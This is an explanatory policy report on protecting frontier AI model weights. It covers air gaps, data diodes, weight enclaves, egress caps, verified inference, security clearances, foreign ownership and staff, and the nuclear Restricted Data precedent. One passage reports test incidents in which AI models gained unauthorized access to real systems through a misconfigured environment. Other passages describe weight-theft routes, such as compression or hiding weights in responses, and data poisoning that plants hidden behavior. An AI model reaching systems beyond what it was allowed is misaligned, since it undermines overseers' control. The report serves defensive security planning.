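An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. In the simplest case, the machines share a room, and no cable or radio link leaves it. An intruder on the internet can't reach the machines, and malicious software that gets in some other way can't send data out over a network. But the people inside still need data from outside, so someone carries it in on a drive, and the drive may also carry malicious software.

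Most classified networks cover many sites, and private cable between all of them would cost too much. Instead, an encryptor at the edge of each site scrambles all data before it reaches a shared line. Government agencies and their contractors can use encryptors the NSA has certified as "Type 1", a higher standard than Thiergart and colleagues require of private developers in the SL5 draft. People often call such a network air-gapped too, although its data travels over outside lines. Its isolation depends on the encryption and on whoever holds the keys.

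A data diode lets data pass in one direction only. A common design is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no means of sending light back, so no software flaw can reverse it. A diode pointing into a classified network can deliver public news or software updates without letting any data out through it. But ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. A diode blocks that confirmation, so the sender has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

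Some information has to leave a classified network, so agencies use guards, which are computers that check each message against a set of rules and block any that break them. A guard might accept only short reports in a fixed format, or hold each message until a person approves it. Guards work best when the permitted messages are simple. A language model's answers are hard to check this way because almost any text or computer code could be a legitimate answer.

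Data diodes have a similar limitation. A model has to receive questions and return answers, so a developer would need one diode pointing in and another pointing out. This setup blocks many of the attacks that depend on a two-way connection, but the outward diode could carry the weights as easily as the answers.

### Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose two layers of isolation. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks but may link several data centers and offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. The second encryptor adds little protection if both use the same weak algorithm. This became a greater concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

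The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves. Only systems that must touch the weights directly go inside, which means those for training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 Network send requests to the model without being able to read the file. The main rules are:

- Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link joins two enclaves directly.
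- Only approved code runs inside, after the developer has tested it and signed it cryptographically.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted drives.
- Cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of the secure area run through a protected route, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

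The rule on signed code covers the small programs that run on the accelerators as well as the main software. An intruder who controls a server could still try to combine several approved operations into one that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prevent this too, but admit that current accelerators lack the mechanisms to do it. Testing and signing code also slows research, because researchers can't immediately try new training ideas on the most capable model. The draft moves much of this research outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI agents can experiment on weaker models.

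Incoming data poses a separate problem because an attacker may have planted text in outside training sets that teaches the model hidden behavior. Under the draft, outside data stays in a separate area until it passes automated checks and human review. Training sets can contain trillions of words, so people could read only a tiny sample, and the draft acknowledges that automated checks are not yet good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

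### The arithmetic of a cap

Limiting the speed of outgoing connections makes model weights take longer to steal. A link of 100 gigabits per second could transmit the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up two terabytes (16 trillion bits), in 160 seconds. With a cap of one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, which is also the period a 2025 export rule used in its security test.

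| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column matters because a thief doesn't have to copy the weights at full size. Companies routinely store weights in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and a version a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time to copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves could also use compression. A developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. If that version is half a terabyte, the cap would have to be about 250 kilobits per second for copying to take six months.

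Extra copies weaken the cap as well. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each may send one megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in under 19 days. The developer has to limit the combined output of all the copies.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclave, so that even an intruder who has taken over every computer inside can't exceed the limit. They leave each developer to calculate the limit from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

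A delay helps mainly if defenders notice the theft before it is complete. Half a weights file is probably of little use, so the intruder has to stay hidden until he has copied nearly all of it, and a six-month delay gives defenders many chances to find him. If they don't, he gets the model, although the developer may have a better one by then.

A cap on the rate of outgoing data does almost nothing to protect small secrets. At one megabit per second, a 300-kilobyte document describing a new training method takes 2.4 seconds to send out, and 50 megabytes of source code take less than seven minutes. RAND thinks that protecting such secrets from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

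### Research use and public services

At four bytes per token, one megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough to keep more than 5,000 people reading continuously. A research staff could work within that limit, particularly if large results stayed inside the enclave. The SL5 draft is written mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for sale to customers.

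A public service needs to send out far more data. If it produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each, it sends 32 megabits per second, or two terabytes in about six days. A cap that allows this traffic would therefore, in theory, let a thief copy two terabytes of weights within a week. In practice, a thief who used the whole connection would leave customers without answers, and the developer would know within minutes. Stealing the weights with only 1 percent of the connection would take about 19 months.

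The protection therefore depends on how much of the outgoing traffic consists of genuine answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses how a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses. It proposes checking whether the model would have produced a given response, which limits how much a thief can hide. This seems better for a mass service than a crude cap on outgoing data, although the system that does the checking needs strong protection of its own.

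Developers can also reduce the amount of data that has to leave the network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary. If nine-tenths of the million tokens were reasoning, the remaining traffic would take 58 days to reach two terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends separating the servers that hold a language model from the machines that send finished results to users. A product that returns pictures or sound needs a fast connection to its customers, but the language model behind it may only need to send text, so its connection can be slow.

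These measures reduce the conflict but don't remove it. A developer that earns most of its money from a popular public service will probably still keep copies of its models outside any enclave that strictly limits outgoing data.

### RAND's design for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses a narrower problem than the SL5 draft. It covers data centers used only for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. RAND proposes purpose-built facilities at SL5 that split the system into strictly separate parts and use one-way diodes.

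The parts exchange messages under formally verified protocols. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design obeys its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only a limited number. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, so the design includes as few features as possible. A proof wouldn't protect the weights if a factory delivered a chip that differed from the design, or if the specification didn't cover some way for data to leave.

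In return, RAND accepts that the facility would have little connectivity, its software would be fixed, and few people could enter. An agency that runs the same model for months might tolerate these limits, but a company that changes its serving software every week could not. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than as a general solution.

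In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. It now thinks that, within those limits, developers could build these facilities with proven technologies. Giving up training and frequent updates makes the problem much easier, which may explain most of the change. But RAND also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim has not yet been tested in practice.

### Anthropic's egress controls

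Anthropic has written in some detail about limiting outgoing data, or "egress". Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls that the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. It presents most of the main controls as established good practice, but calls the limits on outgoing bandwidth more unusual and experimental.

The limits apply to the secure computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. In May 2025, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits "over time" until an intruder could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped the company by forcing it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. For that reason, any developer should probably start early, even with a high limit.

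Anthropic also depends on other companies that host its models. It requires these partners to have equivalent security, and its examples include audit logs, access approvals and penetration tests but not limits on outgoing data. The list isn't exhaustive, so the partners may well have such limits. If a partner doesn't, limits at Anthropic's own sites would do little to protect the copy on that partner's machines.

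Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still lists limits on outgoing data among ten controls that protect the weights, according to a security blog's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic withheld the caveats on six of the ten from the public version and didn't say which six. Secrecy about weak points is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from knowing how low the limits are or whether they cover every copy of the weights.

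Anthropic has changed its position on full isolation more than once. In 2025 it thought it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the egress controls as preparation. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

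Most of that effort went into testing how much the isolation would slow staff down, though the update doesn't quantify the slowdown. The company put other work ahead of physical security to match, so the prototype is better evidence about productivity than about resistance to a state. Anthropic also built another prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic. Anthropic says the aim is to be sure that nobody has tampered with the outputs, but the same kind of check could help expose weights hidden in responses.

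Isolation that depends on software settings can fail through a simple mistake. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The same kind of error could also open a path out of a weights store. Physical barriers, such as a data diode or the lack of a cable connection, are harder to misconfigure than a firewall, which is a good argument for enforcing the most important limits in hardware.

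### Training spread over several sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity in one place may want to split a training run across several data centers. Isolation makes this very difficult. In the usual method, each site works on different data and calculates how the weights should change, and the sites then combine their results before continuing. These proposed changes, called gradients, contain one number per weight. At two bytes per number, the gradients for a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes per exchange, as much as the weights.

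Suppose two sites exchange full gradients every ten seconds. Each site would need to send 1.6 terabits per second. Under a cap of one megabit per second, a single exchange would take six months. A courier who carried a two-terabyte drive between the sites once a day would average about 185 megabits per second, well above the cap, but the sites would combine their results once a day instead of 8,640 times. Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often would help, but probably not enough to fit ordinary training under the cap.

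Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several enclaves may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients on drives once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Each site could spend much of the day generating and scoring attempts with its own copy of the model, so the sites would need to exchange gradients less often. The copies would diverge between exchanges, and the model might learn more slowly or less well.

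Encrypted network links between enclaves would be the obvious solution, but the draft leaves open whether they could ever be safe against a capable state. Caution is reasonable because a link fast enough to exchange full gradients every ten seconds could also send out the entire weights file in that time. The cap on outgoing data would no longer protect the weights on that route, so their security would depend on the encryptors and the site at the other end.

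Distributing a finished model is much easier, as OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos showed. A developer with ten serving sites could send each new version to every site on an encrypted drive and send the keys separately. Even a few dozen deliveries a year would be manageable.

A developer that wants the option of strict isolation therefore has to plan for it when choosing sites. If it builds three medium-sized data centers assuming that fast links will join them, it can't later put them in separate enclaves without giving up the training runs they were meant to share. A single large campus would avoid this, but finding enough power for one could take years.

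## Clearing companies and staff under the industrial security program

Isolated networks and capped connections do little to stop an employee whose job includes handling the weights file. The US government has the same concern about the companies that do its classified work, and addresses it through the National Industrial Security Program. The program vets a company before giving it access to classified information, then vets the employees who need that access. Most of its rules would suit a frontier developer, but a company can't join just because it has valuable assets to protect.

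### What a facility clearance requires

The rules for clearing companies and staff are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Five agencies share the oversight. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees defense contractors and those of many other agencies.

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a stated level. Despite the name, it concerns the company and not a building, and permission to store classified material on the premises is a separate decision. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct and be free of excessive foreign control.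 It must also fill three positions:

- a senior management official, usually the chief executive, who stays accountable for security and can't delegate that accountability;
- a facility security officer, who runs the program from day to day;
- an insider threat official, who collects warning signs about employees from security, computer and personnel records.

All three must normally be US citizens cleared to the same level as the company, although one person may fill more than one position. DCSA also looks at anyone else with a majority stake or real influence over management. It can require them to get a clearance or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. A founder without a clearance could therefore stay on, as long as the role gave them no way to interfere with classified contracts.

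A cleared company must tell DCSA about damaging information on cleared employees, suspicious approaches to them, changes of ownership, and any loss of classified material. It must also report actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations to the FBI, and the rule doesn't limit this duty to places where classified work happens. A developer with a facility clearance would therefore seem to have to report a suspected spy in its commercial research office, which FedRAMP's incident rules would not require.

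DCSA decides how often to inspect the company. It usually gives notice but may arrive without any, and it can examine every area and container the company controls and interview employees in private. Between these inspections, the company inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior management official certifies the result in writing. A company that can't or won't protect classified information loses its clearance. This is a much stronger check than the self-accreditation in the SL5 draft.

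### Foreign investors

Before granting a clearance, the government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, and DCSA weighs them together, including the size of the stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, and the foreign country's record of spying on the United States. A 2025 export rule applied a version of this test to AI data centers.

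The remedy depends mostly on how much power the investor has:

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies that it can be kept away from classified information |
| Minority stake with a right to a board seat | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
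| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats; access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive information normally needs a further government finding |
| Effective ownership or control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the foreign shares, and the owner keeps little more than the financial benefit |

Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of cleared directors and a plan to control what employees and visitors who are not US citizens can access.

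Several frontier developers have taken money from foreign states. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. Suppose such a fund holds 6 percent of a developer and has no right to a board seat. Stakes of 5 percent or more can require a remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*. In this case, a board resolution would probably be enough. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives a similar example, a British investor with 10 percent of the votes and no power to appoint a director. If the fund could appoint a director, the developer would need a security control agreement. If the fund could veto the board's decisions, the developer would need a stronger measure, even if the fund's stake stayed at 6 percent.

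The rights attached to a foreign investment matter more than its size, so a developer that expects to need a clearance should sell foreign investors passive stakes. Foreign loans and sales matter too. A developer that depended on a foreign government for a large data center or much of its revenue might have to change the contract or find other customers. But foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is unlikely to keep a leading developer out of the program altogether, because the government wants the models and has many remedies to choose from.

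The remedies protect classified information, though, and a standard board resolution would not mention commercial weights. A developer could pass a second resolution that bars investors from accessing weights, checkpoints and unpublished methods. This would cost almost nothing and require no one's permission, but DCSA would not check whether the company complied.

### One engineer's clearance

Suppose a developer with a facility clearance wins a contract to run a model on Top Secret data, and one of its engineers has to maintain the system. She must be a US citizen, and an agency must sponsor her for a job that needs the access, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026), a guide RAND researchers wrote for the government.

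An employee seeking a clearance gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire. It asks where she has lived, worked and traveled and who her close associates are, according to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet. Her company's security officer checks that the form is complete, but may not use her answers for anything else or share them within the company.

Investigators then verify the answers and may interview her and people who know her well. An adjudicator, not the investigators, decides whether to clear her, using 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and the handling of protected information. Very few facts disqualify an applicant automatically, and the adjudicator is supposed to judge the whole person. Relatives abroad, for example, would raise questions about foreign influence but wouldn't automatically disqualify her.

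If she passes, she signs a nondisclosure agreement and gets access to the information her job requires. The government then enrolls her in continuous vetting, which regularly checks records for new problems. This has replaced reinvestigating people every several years. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body responsible for vetting reform.

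The engineer will probably wait most of a year. DCSA's latest averages for contractors, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported from a meeting of the program's advisory committee, are:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

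If her case began on January 4, she could expect an answer around September 4. These averages look worse than older figures partly because they cover every case, while the government used to report only the fastest 90 percent. Even by the old measure, cases for the most sensitive positions across the government took 148 days in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, against a target of 75.

A new employee may not have to wait for the full investigation to start work. Agencies can make a preliminary decision after checking the forms, fingerprints and most useful records, which took 24 days on average for the most sensitive positions in the third quarter. About 80 percent of people in vetting can start work this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data.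 This shortcut is risky for AI weights because a thief needs to copy the file only once, and could do so months before the full investigation turned up a reason to deny him clearance.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances grew steadily from fiscal 2022 to 2025. It also found that 86 percent of the official timeliness statistics it analyzed were inaccurate and made the process look faster than it was, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a recruitment firm's blog post. In continuous vetting, the number of cases waiting for investigators to follow up an alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

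For an AI developer, clearing the company is likely to be quicker than clearing the staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) aims to vet 90 percent of companies, including their foreign ties, within 14 days of receiving a complete package. If a company's foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) requires a remedy, DCSA aims to put it in place within 45 days on average.

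### Why a developer can't opt in

A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a facility clearance; the company can't apply on its own. The company must also need access to classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. Commercial weights aren't classified, so a developer that only wants to protect its weights doesn't qualify, even if it is willing to accept the inspections.

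A classified contract lets the developer request clearances for the people who work on that contract, but it must keep the number to a minimum, and the rules forbid it to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The developer could get a clearance for the engineer in the example but not for the colleague who runs the commercial cluster, even if that colleague can copy the same model. DCSA can also end the developer's own clearance when the need for access ends.

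The companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on classified networks will need cleared engineers to install and maintain it. If those engineers also build the commercial serving system, their vetting would help protect the commercial weights too, but that would depend on how a company happens to assign its staff.

The government could also create a genuine need by sharing classified intelligence about the spies who target AI companies. The Department of Homeland Security already has a program for sharing classified information with selected organizations to protect critical infrastructure. A developer's security chief would have an obvious use for such briefings, but it would be much harder to argue that the technician who replaces failed accelerators needs them.

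### Two ways around the obstacle

*Personnel Screening* outlines two approaches that the SL5 Task Force is developing. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates the developer's staff and adjudicates their cases. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority.

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes. Developers would mainly want to know what that assistance includes, which could be anything from advice on interview questions to a search of intelligence files.

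The second answer is a private scheme, the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) Framework, which a developer could adopt without the government. It sorts staff into five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by the sensitivity of what they can access, with stricter vetting and monitoring at higher tiers. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher-tier role or whose behavior triggers an alert. People may have provisional access during vetting, but only with extra safeguards.

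The rescreening intervals add little protection on their own. They differ by only five months between the bottom and top tiers, and if a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer a month after her last check, she would not be checked again for a year. The added protection at the top tiers therefore has to come from deeper initial checks and closer monitoring, and the task force describes vetting at that level as an active area of research.

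A private investigator can check court records, verify past jobs and talk to former colleagues, but can't find out whether an intelligence agency has seen an applicant meeting a foreign officer. The private scheme would therefore probably work reasonably well against employees with money troubles or a grudge, but poorly against a trained agent with a clean record, the person SL5 is supposed to stop. The task force concedes that SenL would benefit greatly from information the government holds, and SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes the question of whether private vetting can be enough for SL5.

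Privacy is also harder to protect when the employer does the vetting. In the government's system, the company may not use what it sees on an engineer's clearance form, and someone outside the company decides whether to clear her. Under a private scheme, her employer could hold a file on her debts, health and family. A developer could avoid this by hiring an outside firm that keeps the details and reports only whether she passed, which should also make employees more candid.

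### Background checks and monitoring

Private employers have less legal freedom than government agencies to investigate their staff. Some intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, for example, but federal law bars most private employers from using them.

State laws add further limits. The task force names California and Illinois as places where monitoring may be difficult, and several leading developers are based in San Francisco. California requires an employer to give notice and get written permission before an outside firm compiles a background report. The state's privacy law also gives employees rights over the data a company collects about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which high-security doors often use, and lets people sue over violations.

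Most of these rules allow the practice with notice and consent. A developer could comply with them when monitoring a few dozen people who had agreed to close scrutiny in return for an unusual job. Monitoring thousands of employees the same way would be much harder to justify and would probably drive some of them to competitors.

### Foreign staff

The citizenship rules would harm a developer more than any other part of the program. Only US citizens can hold a clearance. A noncitizen with rare and urgently needed skills can receive a limited access authorization for a specific contract. This authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, and it covers only what the government may release to that person's own country. Permanent residents count as noncitizens, however long they have lived in the United States.

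Developers don't routinely publish the citizenship of their research staff, so it is hard to know how many people a citizens-only rule would remove. Just Security, citing The Information, writes that in 2026 administration officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. Such a ban would affect far more people than the few who can copy the weights.

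A developer that voluntarily restricts jobs to citizens could be breaking the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more employees to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination. A company can therefore insist on citizens for classified jobs under a classified contract, but the exception does not cover a company that adopts the same rule on its own to protect commercial weights.

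The act doesn't protect people on temporary work visas from citizenship discrimination, so a developer could more easily turn away a British engineer on a visa than a refugee from a hostile country. The act covers hiring and firing, so it is less clear that it would stop a company from moving an existing employee away from the weights. But other civil rights laws forbid national origin discrimination in assignments as well as hiring, and some courts have let noncitizens sue under an older statute on equal rights in contracts, so a developer would need a lawyer before drawing up any list of acceptable nationalities.

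A private scheme like SenL should therefore screen people individually rather than by nationality. This would probably improve security too, since citizens also spy, and a researcher excluded for her nationality may take what she knows to a laboratory abroad. But investigators can check someone's history in Ohio much more easily than in a country whose government won't cooperate. The task force has not settled what would count as equivalent screening for noncitizens and foreign offices. Until somebody does, a developer could give people it can't check thoroughly full use of the models but no access to the raw weights file.

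### How small the cleared group can be

The burden of vetting depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. If only a few dozen did, as some of RAND's experts wanted, even slow and intrusive checks would be practical. The developer could pay those people well for the inconvenience, most foreign staff would be unaffected, and the government would have few cases to process.

The number is hard to keep that low. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. The SL5 draft requires people inside a Red Zone to work in pairs, so each post needs about 8.4. Suppose that a developer runs ten sites, each with one pair of technicians on duty, and shares one pair of weights administrators and one pair of security monitors among them. It needs about 100 people:

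| Post | Pairs on duty | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians at ten sites | 10 | 84 |
| Weights administrators | 1 | 8.4 |
| Security monitors | 1 | 8.4 |
| Total | 12 | 100.8 |

This leaves out several groups who may be able to get the weights indirectly. Engineers who write the code that runs on the accelerators could hide a leak in it, and whoever manages the company's login system could make themselves an administrator. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights themselves. If a cloud company hosts the model, some of its staff belong on the list too, and the developer may have no power to vet them.

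Turnover makes it worse. If 15 of the 100 leave each year and each replacement waits 243 days for a clearance, about ten posts at any time will be empty or filled by people with provisional access. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to make exceptions, and each exception gives someone who hasn't been fully vetted the ability to copy the weights.

The case for a small group still holds, since 100 people is a small fraction of a large developer's staff. But the developer should probably reduce access before it starts vetting. Technicians make up most of the total, and many of them could be taken off the list if servers erased the weights and keys from memory before anyone opened a rack. Others could be removed if no single login could change the access rules. Everyone still on the list would need the full checks, including the executives who can order an exception.

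## Restricted Data and the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs

The industrial security program covers a company only while it does classified work for the government, whereas the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon information secret no matter who produces it. The act is therefore the obvious precedent for a law protecting weights that no agency has bought. But it has a weak record in court, and Congress wrote it for a different kind of secret.

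### Secret from birth

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still defines it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition as all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mostly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

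The act leaves out anything that the government has formally removed from the category.

Unlike ordinary classified information, an idea on one of the listed subjects is secret as soon as someone has it, even if no official has decided to classify it and the government doesn't own or control it. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase appears in the act. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government therefore doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it. The rule applies to students as well as weapons laboratories. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, and whose work the government classified.

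Officials still decide how sensitive a piece of Restricted Data is and can grade it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. An outsider may therefore learn that his work is secret only after showing it to the Energy Department.

### Access, release and punishment

The Energy Department has its own security clearances. A Q clearance, roughly equal to Top Secret, allows access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, and an L clearance is enough for Confidential. The department keeps its most sensitive weapon information in compartments called Sigmas, which require separate approval even for people with a Q clearance. Sigma 18, for example, covers information that would help someone build a weapon from a proven American design.

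*Safeguards and Security Matters*, a chapter of federal law, requires a background investigation for anyone at a nuclear weapons laboratory or production plant who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present, even if they don't handle the data. In a data center, the same wording would cover the mechanic who repairs the cooling pumps as well as the engineer who can copy the weights.

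Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the Energy Department must release Restricted Data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and must keep the whole category under review. But Restricted Data has no expiry date, whereas most ordinary classified records are declassified by default after 25 years. The department can also move information about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. That move used to be irreversible. Congress made it reversible in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013 because some of the information revealed weapon designs, according to FAS's *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data*.

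Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, and did so in 1979.

### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced the rest together from public sources. The editors thought official secrecy kept ordinary citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. They titled his article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". On February 27, 1979, they sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical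 details.

The department concluded that much of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused. On March 8 the government sued, and the next day Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication.

The government conceded that some of the information was already public but argued that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had published before. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, supported this argument in a sworn statement. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the material and that other countries already had it or could get it.

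In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) sided with the government. He thought the magazine's article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He based his decision on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war.

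In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the history described events at least three years old and no specific statute had forbidden its publication. When the parties didn't agree to the mediation he proposed, he issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. As far as he knew, it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

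The lawsuit led more people to look into the secret. In May a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bombs that the government had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the bomb's main principles in an 18-page letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government sued *The Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, to stop it from printing the letter. But on September 16 *The Press Connection*, a small newspaper in Madison, published the whole letter, as *The Progressive* recounts in *Wrestling with Leviathan*.

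The government abandoned its case the next day. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that week, says the government's nuclear experts were especially upset because they believed some of the letter came from leaks of the government's secret court filings. If they were right, the case helped expose the information it was meant to protect. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

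The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit never considered whether Warren was right. Its decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of the word "dismissed". So nobody knows whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that this is still the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets, and Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

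### What nuclear secrecy cost science

*Restricted Data* (2021), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, is the fullest account of the regime. Two episodes in the book are close precedents for frontier AI developers because private companies produced the secrets.

In the 1960s, several American companies were developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, feared that cheap centrifuges would help other countries make bombs, and in 1967 it ended the private work. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands still started their own centrifuge business in the 1970s.

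KMS, a Michigan company, came under the same rules around 1970, when one of its physicists had ideas for producing fusion energy with lasers. The physics was close to that of a hydrogen bomb, so the commission treated the ideas as Restricted Data. It let KMS continue at its own expense, but only under the commission's secrecy rules. A company in that position can't publish its results or freely explain them to its investors.

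The government has loosened its secrecy rules when they slowed its own programs. In 1958, for example, the United States and Britain declassified most of their research on controlled fusion, hoping that open exchange would speed it up. Officials overseeing a secrecy regime for AI would have to choose between secrecy and faster progress far more often, because the field moves faster and far more of its researchers work outside the government.

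### How a weights file differs from a bomb design

| | Hydrogen bomb design | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The main principles fit in a letter | About two terabytes for a trillion-parameter model |
| What a thief still needs | Nuclear material, factories and specialists | Accelerators and the software to run the model |
| Who produced it | Government laboratories and their contractors | Companies, with investors' money |
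| Who uses it | The armed forces | Businesses and the public |
| Useful life | Decades | Perhaps a year or two before rivals catch up |

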